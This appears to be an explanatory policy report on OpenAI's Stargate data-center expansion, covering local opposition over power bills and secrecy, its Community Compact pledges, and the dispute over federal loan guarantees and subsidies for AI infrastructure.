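OpenAI's main proposal for benefiting communities beyond tax revenue was the AI Economic Zone, which would combine faster permits with a share of compute for public universities in states that subsidized a project. The universities would use the compute for research labs and developer hubs suited to local industries. OpenAI suggested that Kansas might have a hub for AI in farming.

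Daniel Goetzel, who assessed the plan for the Harvard Kennedy School, thinks data centers are a good source of tax revenue but a poor long-term development strategy alone, and that communities should use their bargaining power while companies are rushing to build. OpenAI would get quick approvals and financial incentives. Local governments would get construction jobs, a low to moderate number of permanent jobs, and tax revenue, but would also face a strained grid and the environmental and political risks of a faster review. Universities would get compute they could not otherwise afford. In exchange, they might have to share research and data with OpenAI, and they could become tied to one company before anyone knows which AI developers will last.

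Goetzel lists the size of the universities' share as still to be determined. Even 1% of a 5 GW campus would be 20,000 GPUs, far more than most universities own, but a company could satisfy a vague requirement with a few credits for its products.

Goetzel wrote before any zone had formally launched, and projects since then have gone ahead through separate local deals. The site in Pike County, Ohio, comes closest to the original idea, because part of it is cleaned-up federal land that once held a uranium enrichment plant. Some states have become less eager to speed up projects. In August 2026, Texas governor Greg Abbott, who had until then supported the industry, paused new grid connections for data centers.

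### Bills, water and secrecy

Rising electricity prices are the strongest issue for opponents of data centers. Gioino (2026), in *The midterms didn’t stop the AI buildout. They simply repriced it*, cites a poll in which more than 70% of Americans said they would oppose a data center near them, most often for this reason.

A large new electricity customer can raise or lower other people's bills. Utilities have to maintain their lines and power plants however much electricity they sell, so a data center that pays a fair share of those fixed costs can make power cheaper for everyone else. Researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and the Brattle Group, a consultancy, found in 2025 that prices had tended to rise less since 2019 in states where demand grew faster.

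When supply is tight, though, extra demand raises the price for all customers. PJM, which runs the grid in all or part of 13 eastern and midwestern states, holds auctions in which power plant owners commit to being available when demand peaks. Its independent market monitor estimated that existing and expected data centers added $9.3 billion to the cost of the auction for 2025–26, and much of that reaches household bills. The opponents therefore have a strong case in Ohio and Pennsylvania, which PJM serves. The national evidence supports them less, but it stops in 2024, before the largest AI campuses opened.

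OpenAI's *Stargate Community* (January 2026) promised that every Stargate site would cover its own energy costs so that local prices would not rise. Microsoft had made a similar promise a week earlier, according to The Energy Mag's *OpenAI Joins Microsoft in Pledging Data Centers Will Not Shift Energy Costs* (2026).

In Milam County, Texas, OpenAI's partner SB Energy plans to build new power plants and storage to supply most of the campus's electricity. In Michigan, the utility will use its existing power plants, and the project will pay for a new battery. Even a company that pays in full for its own electricity and grid connection can push up the market price for its neighbors. New power plants prevent this much better than a battery does because they add to supply.

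The water objection looks weaker, at least at OpenAI's sites, where closed-loop or similar cooling systems recirculate the same water. Abilene's mayor said the campus there would use half as much water in a year as the city uses in a day. That is a small amount for a project of that size, though it doesn't include the water consumed by the power plants that supply the campus.

Secrecy is harder to defend, because a town can't weigh a tax break properly without knowing what the economic estimates assume. Some developers have local officials sign nondisclosure agreements, so residents learn about a project only when it is nearly settled. Save Abilene complains that few residents knew about the deal before the vote and that the city's development agency would not tell journalists how it had calculated the deal's $4 billion economic impact.

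### From Chinese accounts to the midterms

OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (June 2026) described a group of ChatGPT accounts, since banned, that the company named "Data Center Bandwagon." The users, probably staff at a private Chinese company working for provincial governments, posed as Americans and posted comments and comics on X about data centers raising household bills. Most of the posts got little or no response.

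OpenAI called the debate legitimate and said the operation had latched onto concerns people already had. The comics drew on a regional newspaper's real reporting about capacity auctions. The episode is reasonable evidence that someone in China wanted to slow American construction, but it has no bearing on whether the complaint is true, and there is no sign that it created the opposition. Nickel, Khorram and Wendler (2026), in *OpenAI says China launched influence campaign to shape US attitudes*, predicted that the report would nonetheless fuel Republican claims of foreign meddling.

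By early October, OpenAI had also formed a lobbying group, the American Infrastructure Alliance, with the investment firms Blackstone and SoftBank. The group's first task is to stop states from blocking AI data centers, according to Cawley (2026) in *OpenAI, Blackstone, Softbank form US data center lobbying group*.

The day before the midterm elections, Politico published a memo by Lehane called "2028: The AI Election." In it he mentioned the Chinese accounts and imagined Democratic presidential candidates raising their hands for a moratorium on data centers, with the US losing its AI lead to China six months later because it lacked compute. He wrote that support for a moratorium could be "the 2028 version of the 2002 vote to go to war in Iraq," which hurt several Democrats politically for years.

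The memo included polling in which 66% of voters supported continued AI development and 24% wanted a pause, according to *OpenAI’s policy chief sets five AI tests for 2028* (Stanciuc, 2026). But most of that 66% also wanted stronger safeguards, and people can favor AI in general while opposing a data center near their homes.

The next day's results suggest that many do. Ballotpedia, which tracks elections, counted 41 local measures on data centers in 10 states, and the side favoring data centers lost all but one. Democrats won both houses of Congress after campaigning for limits on construction. Limits had some Republican support too. Vivek Ramaswamy, who ran for governor of Ohio, had promised a moratorium until the legislature acted.

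Gioino argues that voters wanted limits rather than bans. That is true of Grove City, Ohio, where 55% voted to require a public vote on large projects, and of Perry, Ohio, where 87% voted to make developers who want tax breaks post financial guarantees and meet noise limits. It is less true of Sunbury, Ohio, which banned data centers above 25 MW by 79% to 21%. That limit is effectively a ban for a company like OpenAI, since a 5 GW campus would be 200 times too large.

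### The Community Compact

On November 5, three days after the Iraq comparison became public, Lehane wrote that voters had made their concerns clear and "we need to listen and respond with concrete action." OpenAI announced a National Community Compact and a Compute Campus Policy Blueprint in *Setting a new standard for responsible AI infrastructure*. According to Moon's *OpenAI says it will protect local resources and report on the impact* (2026), OpenAI said it had planned the pledges before the vote. That is credible, since its January promise and an August letter to Texas already contained parts of them.

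Under the Compact, OpenAI promises to:

- pay for the electricity and grid upgrades its campuses need, with financial guarantees to protect other customers if it delays, shrinks or cancels a project;
- cut its power use when demand on the grid is high;
- publish construction plans and independent noise studies, and report water and electricity use;
- stop requiring officials to sign nondisclosure agreements, with exceptions for security, trade secrets and other sensitive information;
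- write a local compact for each site, publish yearly updates and name a contact for residents.

The guarantees are the most valuable addition. Without them, a utility's other customers could end up paying for a power plant built for a campus that never opens. Google and Anthropic have also promised to cover electricity costs (Deutscher, 2026, *OpenAI makes new data center commitments, AI policy recommendations*).

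The Compact applies only to campuses that OpenAI owns and operates, which seems to exclude several of its best-known sites. At Abilene, Crusoe developed the buildings and Oracle owns the chips. Related Digital is developing the Michigan site for Oracle, and Microsoft is building one of the Wisconsin campuses. The January pledge was vaguer but covered every Stargate site. The Compact is voluntary, so residents can hold OpenAI to it only where a contract, a utility regulator or a law makes the terms binding.

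OpenAI has also committed $80 million beyond its taxes in Effingham County, Georgia, where it plans a 3.2 GW campus. The money includes $4.8 million for free school meals for the county's 14,000 students. This is real help for families, but the whole package is only about a quarter of one percent of the campus's cost, which TechRadar puts at $30 billion. OpenAI will spread the $80 million over the life of the project, according to Data Centre Magazine.

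The new name, "compute campuses," drew criticism. In *OpenAI turns on the charm after voters turned on data centers* (Sataua, 2026), the brand strategist Allen Adamson said, "A campus implies a university, not a warehouse." Brendan Steinhauser, a Republican strategist who campaigns for AI safeguards, thought residents would still see something big and ugly that used their water and raised their bills.

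The blueprint may matter more than the name or the pledges. It proposes laws requiring all data center developers to cover their electricity costs, limiting nondisclosure agreements, and rewarding companies for using less power at peak times. Laws like these would apply to sites the Compact doesn't cover and to OpenAI's competitors. They would also give residents rules they could enforce, which voters in Perry have already secured for themselves.

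## Whether the federal government should share the cost

OpenAI has told host communities that it will cover its own costs. But it has argued in Washington since November 2024 that the federal government should take on some of the financial risk of building AI infrastructure, through purchases, guarantees, loans or tax credits.

### The case for and against public money

OpenAI's argument begins with the cost, which has risen. In 2024 the company estimated that a 5 GW campus would cost $100 billion, or $20 billion per gigawatt. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Shackelford* puts the cost of a 1.4 GW campus near Abilene at $53 billion, and its *OpenAI Stargate Milam* puts the cost of an 857 MW campus elsewhere in Texas at $32.5 billion. Both come to about $38 billion per gigawatt, nearly double OpenAI's 2024 estimate.

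OpenAI warns that private markets alone might not pay for all of this infrastructure. That is plausible for power lines and new kinds of reactor, which take years to build and decades to pay off. Because demand from AI could fade before then, a private lender may charge more or refuse to lend, even if the country would gain from the project.

A government guarantee makes such loans cheaper and larger. In an invented example, lenders would put $60 billion into a $100 billion campus at 8% interest. If the government promised to repay them should the owners default, they might lend $80 billion at 5%. The owners would then need $20 billion of their own money instead of $40 billion, so that $40 billion could start two campuses, and their interest rate would be over a third lower. Taxpayers would pay nothing if the owners repaid their loans.

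OpenAI also argued that the country would keep something of lasting value. It compared its plans to the interstate highways and called the resulting power plants "strategic national assets." The argument is strongest for the grid, because households and factories could still use a transmission line built for OpenAI's data centers if the company went bankrupt. Its chips, however, would be out of date within a few years.

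Critics answer that somebody still carries the risk. In the example above, if the owners had a one-in-ten chance of default and the government recovered half of what it paid out, taxpayers would lose $4 billion on average. Charging the owners a $4 billion fee would make the deal fair. Without a fee, taxpayers would lose $40 billion if the project failed. If it succeeded, the owners would keep the profits and taxpayers would gain nothing directly.

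The highway comparison also supports the critics' argument. The federal government paid about 90% of the cost of the interstates, but the states own them and anyone can drive on them. OpenAI proposed public backing for projects that private companies would own.

### How the requests grew

In November 2024, OpenAI proposed backstops only for energy projects. Two months later, it extended the idea to AI infrastructure in general and gave new power sources as an example. It named two tools, purchase commitments and "credit enhancements," a term for anything that makes a loan safer for the lender.

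On March 13, 2025, Lehane (2025) wrote to the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), which was collecting ideas for the Trump administration's AI Action Plan. This time he started with data centers, which he said require a lot of capital, especially for newcomers competing with the big cloud companies. He backed several measures that he credited to the administration: a sovereign wealth fund, "government offtake and guarantees," tax credits and loans. Offtake is a commitment to buy what a project produces, in this case compute. The government would get computing power it needed, and investors would see there was a market.

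In September OpenAI extended its proposals to chips. The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 had subsidized American chip factories, but factories also need customers, so OpenAI proposed federal loan guarantees for AI companies that buy US-made chips. The guarantees were meant to let these companies commit to large orders and give manufacturers more confidence to build. OpenAI listed lower financing costs for the AI companies as one of the benefits. It also wanted the government to use the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law, to give AI projects priority for turbines and transformers.

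Lehane (2025) sent OSTP a longer list of requests on October 27. His main request was for Congress to extend the Advanced Manufacturing Investment Credit (AMIC), a CHIPS Act tax credit for semiconductor factories, to the chip supply chain, grid equipment, AI servers and AI data centers. He also proposed a national reserve of materials such as copper and electrical steel, and grants, loans and loan guarantees for manufacturers, particularly where Chinese state support distorts the market for those materials.

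To support this, Lehane cited an internal OpenAI estimate that the first $1 trillion invested in AI infrastructure could add more than 5% to GDP over three years. A trillion dollars is over 3% of annual US output, so a good part of that growth may just be the spending.

The AMIC request could have been the most expensive of the requests. Congress had raised the credit from 25% to 35% that July. If it covered the whole cost of the $53 billion campus near Abilene, the Treasury would give up almost $19 billion. Most of that would go to whoever owns the buildings and chips, though owners such as Oracle could pass some of it on to OpenAI through lower prices. Unlike a guarantee, which costs taxpayers money only when a project fails, the credit would cost them money on every project that received it.

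### The "backstop" dispute

Few people outside Washington paid attention to these requests until November 5, 2025, when OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, spoke at a Wall Street Journal conference. According to the transcript in Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *OpenAI Sarah Friar sparks firestorm in suggesting federal government “backstop” or “guarantee”* (2025), she said OpenAI was looking to banks, private equity and perhaps government to help finance chips. She said a government "backstop" or guarantee would cut the cost of financing and let companies borrow more relative to their own money. When the interviewer asked whether she meant a federal backstop for chip investment, she answered "Exactly," but added that nothing was in the works.

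Many people took this as a request for a bailout. Late that night Friar posted that OpenAI was not seeking a backstop for its infrastructure commitments and that the word had "muddied the point," according to Quartz's *OpenAI walks back remarks about government support for its AI spending spree*.

David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, ruled out a federal bailout the next day. According to Dataconomy, he reasoned that the US has at least five major developers of frontier models and that "if one fails, others will take its place." He said the government would concentrate on permits and electric power.

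Altman then wrote that OpenAI did not "have or want government guarantees for OpenAI datacenters" and that taxpayers should not rescue companies that make bad decisions. He said the only loan guarantees OpenAI had discussed were for chip factories in the US. Reuters' *OpenAI discussed government loan guarantees for chip plants, not data centers* (2025) adds that the company had not formally applied for any. Altman also saw a role for governments in building their own AI infrastructure, and The Standard's *OpenAI boss calls on governments to build AI infrastructure* led with that part of his post. Public ownership would answer the critics better than a guarantee, since the public would own what it had paid for.

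OpenAI's plans caused alarm because of their scale. Altman said the company had commitments of $1.4 trillion over eight years, an average of $175 billion a year, but he expected its annualized revenue to be just over $20 billion by the end of 2025.

Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, wrote to Sacks and OSTP's director, Michael Kratsios, about the matter on November 18. Her letter, published by the Senate Banking Committee (2025), said OpenAI had lost $13.5 billion in the first half of 2025, more than three dollars for every dollar of revenue. She suspected that the company was deliberately entangling itself with the government and the wider economy so that Washington would have to step in. She asked what aid the administration planned, whether it would use the AMIC or the Defense Production Act for AI companies, whether officials had discussed a backstop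 with those companies, and how taxpayers would share in any gains.

Senator Elizabeth Warren called tax credits and guarantees important tools for critical industries and did not oppose them in principle. According to her office's *Warren Presses OpenAI CEO on Spending Commitments and Bailout Requests* (2026), the White House never answered her questions. She put similar questions to Altman on January 29, 2026.

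### Whether the denial fits the documents

Altman's account of the chip factories matches OpenAI's published requests. In October, Lehane had asked for loans and guarantees for manufacturers. A factory that makes chips for many customers is also the easiest kind of project to defend as a national asset.

His post left out guarantees for buying chips. OpenAI had publicly endorsed them two months earlier, so Friar was describing company policy, if clumsily. Chips are also the largest cost of an AI data center, so a federal guarantee for chips would give a company much of what it would want from a guarantee for the data center.

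Altman was probably right that OpenAI had no guarantee for data centers, but his claim that it had never wanted one is harder to accept. Lehane's March letter supported "guarantees" in a passage about the cost of building data centers. The letter does not flatly contradict Altman, because Lehane was writing about the industry and may have meant guaranteed government purchases. But the October request to extend the AMIC to data centers was only ten days old when Altman wrote. A tax credit isn't a guarantee, but taxpayers would still have paid part of the cost. Tom's Hardware's *Sam Altman backs away from OpenAI's statements about possible U.S. gov't AI* made a similar point, that the company was disowning guarantees while lobbying for broader subsidies.

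Warren overstated one detail when she wrote that OpenAI wanted to use the Defense Production Act for grants or loan guarantees that could prop up its data centers. Lehane had proposed using the act to fund makers of grid equipment and raw materials, which would help OpenAI only indirectly.

### What Washington has done

The administration has been most generous with permits and has lent money mainly for power.

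| What OpenAI wanted | What the federal government did |
|---|---|
| AMIC for AI servers and data centers | Congress raised the credit for chip factories to 35% in July 2025 but did not add data centers |
| Faster permits and the SPEED Act, a bill to shorten environmental reviews | Trump ordered faster permits for large data centers in July 2025; the House passed the SPEED Act that December |
| Standard rules for connecting large power users to the grid | The Energy Department asked the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission in October 2025 to write them |
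| Money for transmission lines | The Energy Department canceled a $4.9 billion guarantee for the Grain Belt Express line in July 2025, then guaranteed $1.6 billion for the utility AEP in October |
| Federal loans for power plants | The Energy Department lent Constellation $1 billion in November 2025 to restart a reactor at Three Mile Island |
| Government purchases of compute | The White House approved $9 billion for AI at the spy agencies in May 2026 |

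Most of these steps date from 2025, and Congress or the regulators may have gone further since. OpenAI can't take credit for all of them, because utilities, chipmakers and other AI companies wanted many of the same things.

Sacks ruled out only rescuing a company that fails. In his July 2025 permitting order, Trump directed the Commerce Department to start offering financial support to large data center projects and listed loans, loan guarantees, grants, tax incentives and purchase agreements as options. The order allowed the government to take on risk before any failure, which is what OpenAI had been requesting.

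### How Stargate has paid its way

Stargate is the best test of whether private money is enough. In October 2025, Lehane reported nearly 7 GW of planned capacity at six sites and over $400 billion of investment over three years. OpenAI's *Building the compute infrastructure for the Intelligence Age* (2026) reports that by April 29, 2026, the company had passed its goal of securing 10 GW in the US by 2029 and added more than 3 GW in 90 days.

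Most of the "secured" capacity has yet to be built. That same month, Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026) projected that seven US sites would exceed 9 GW in total by 2029. Only 0.3 GW was running, all of it at Abilene. Abilene had reached 824 MW by November, about 8% of the 10 GW goal. Neither of the other two Texas campuses had any computing power online in July, and the New Mexico site was still under construction in September.

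OpenAI has paid for little of this up front. Its partners build the campuses and usually own the chips, and OpenAI pays to use them over many years. The largest such deal, worth more than $300 billion over five years, is with Oracle, which agreed in July 2025 to develop up to 4.5 GW of capacity, according to Converge Digest. Oracle owns the chips at the campus near Abilene, and SoftBank owns those in Milam County.

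SB Energy will own the Pike County, Ohio, campus announced in August 2026, and OpenAI has signed a 20-year lease, according to Deutscher's *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank’s SB Energy* (2026). SB Energy also plans a $33 billion power plant and $4.2 billion of transmission lines. The campus will have 8 GW of computing capacity, and the first 800 MW should open in 2028, according to Axios' *OpenAI announces massive data center in Ohio with Nvidia guarantee* (2026). An earlier report, relayed in Reuters' *OpenAI weighs leasing Ohio data center with Nvidia backing, The Information reports* (2026), put the total cost at $500 billion or more.

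Nvidia is backstopping the first 4.25 GW. It will reportedly cover SB Energy's losses if OpenAI abandons the lease and SB Energy can't find another tenant, and make up the difference if SB Energy has to sell the site for less than it is worth, up to $105 billion. This is very close to what Friar described in November 2025, except that a chipmaker is taking the risk instead of taxpayers.

So far, the evidence from data centers is against OpenAI's claim that private markets might not be enough. Investors and suppliers committed hundreds of billions of dollars without a federal guarantee, though they had other public help, including local tax breaks and, in Ohio, some federal land. The claim may still hold for long transmission lines and new reactors, which have no supplier as rich as Nvidia to back them.

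The private arrangement is also vulnerable to a fall in demand for AI. Nvidia is guaranteeing the lease of a customer that will fill the building with Nvidia chips. It is also investing $1.5 billion in SB Energy (Rooprai and Bautzer, 2026, *Nvidia to provide up to $105 billion guarantee for OpenAI’s Ohio data*). If demand fell sharply, Nvidia would lose chip sales just as its guarantees came due. Sacks's reasoning that competitors could take over a failed company's data centers applies when one company fails because of its own mistakes, but not when a slump hits OpenAI, Oracle, SoftBank and Nvidia together. A future government could then face strong pressure to step in, whatever Sacks said in 2025. Warren's worry about entanglement is therefore better founded than the narrower charge that OpenAI asked for a bailout.

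### From backstops to "strategic compute"

In 2026, OpenAI's requests put more emphasis on what the public would get in return. On April 6, it released 20 proposals titled "Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age." One, as summarized in OpenAI's *20 Ideas for AI-Era Industrial Policy*, was to expand the energy infrastructure that AI needs through public-private models. Another was to create a public wealth fund that would invest on behalf of all citizens and pay them cash, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Advocates Electric Grid, Safety Net Spending for New AI Era* (2026).

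A fund like that could meet the critics' main objection if companies that received public backing had to give it shares. OpenAI's summary did not connect the two ideas, and the company called the whole set of proposals "early and exploratory." Eryk Salvaggio (2026) was unimpressed. In *OpenAI’s New ‘Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age’ is a Policymercial*, he saw a company presenting itself, as always, as a responsible steward while it faced more competition and prepared to sell shares to the public.

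On May 26 Lehane (2026) made a more concrete request. He wrote to the leaders of both parties in Congress about "strategic compute," a supply of chips, data centers, power and technical staff that the government would control and keep ready for national security. He argued that new models arrive every few months but data centers take much longer to build, so an agency that doesn't arrange computing capacity before it needs a model will have nowhere to run it. His example was Los Alamos National Laboratory, which could use OpenAI's o3 model for security research because it already had a suitable supercomputer. He mentioned the $9 billion for spy agencies and urged Congress to think beyond a one-time payment.

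This is the easiest of OpenAI's proposals for public money to justify, because the government would be buying something it can use. Lehane compared it to the Strategic Petroleum Reserve, the country's emergency stock of oil. But chips don't keep for decades as oil does, so the government would have to replace its stock every few years, and much of that spending could go to companies like OpenAI and its suppliers.

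The idea also began partly as a way to attract investors. OpenAI's *Ideas to Power Democratic AI* (2025) proposed an "American AI Leadership Reserve" of compute under long-term contract and said it would send "a strong market signal" to foreign capital. A long government contract reassures lenders much as a guarantee does. Whether taxpayers get a good deal depends on the price and on whether agencies buy only what they need. Lehane's letter gave neither an amount nor a price.

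### Lobbying and donations

OpenAI's disclosed spending on federal lobbying rose from $260,000 in 2023 to $1.76 million in 2024 and about $3 million in 2025. These sums are small compared with the support it has requested, and they exclude its work in the states, where it now has the American Infrastructure Alliance.

OpenAI's executives have given far more. Altman gave $1 million to Trump's inauguration, and Greg Brockman and his wife, Anna, gave $25 million in 2025 to MAGA Inc., the main super PAC supporting Trump. (A super PAC is a political committee that can raise and spend unlimited amounts.) The Brockmans also helped launch Leading the Future, a super PAC that opposes strict state regulation of AI. It started with more than $100 million in commitments from the Brockmans, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and others.

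Warren cited the industry's donations as a reason to fear a bailout. The donations are a fair reason to watch the administration closely, but there is no sign that they have bought OpenAI a federal guarantee, and its competitors are also eligible for the financial support that Trump's permitting order allows.
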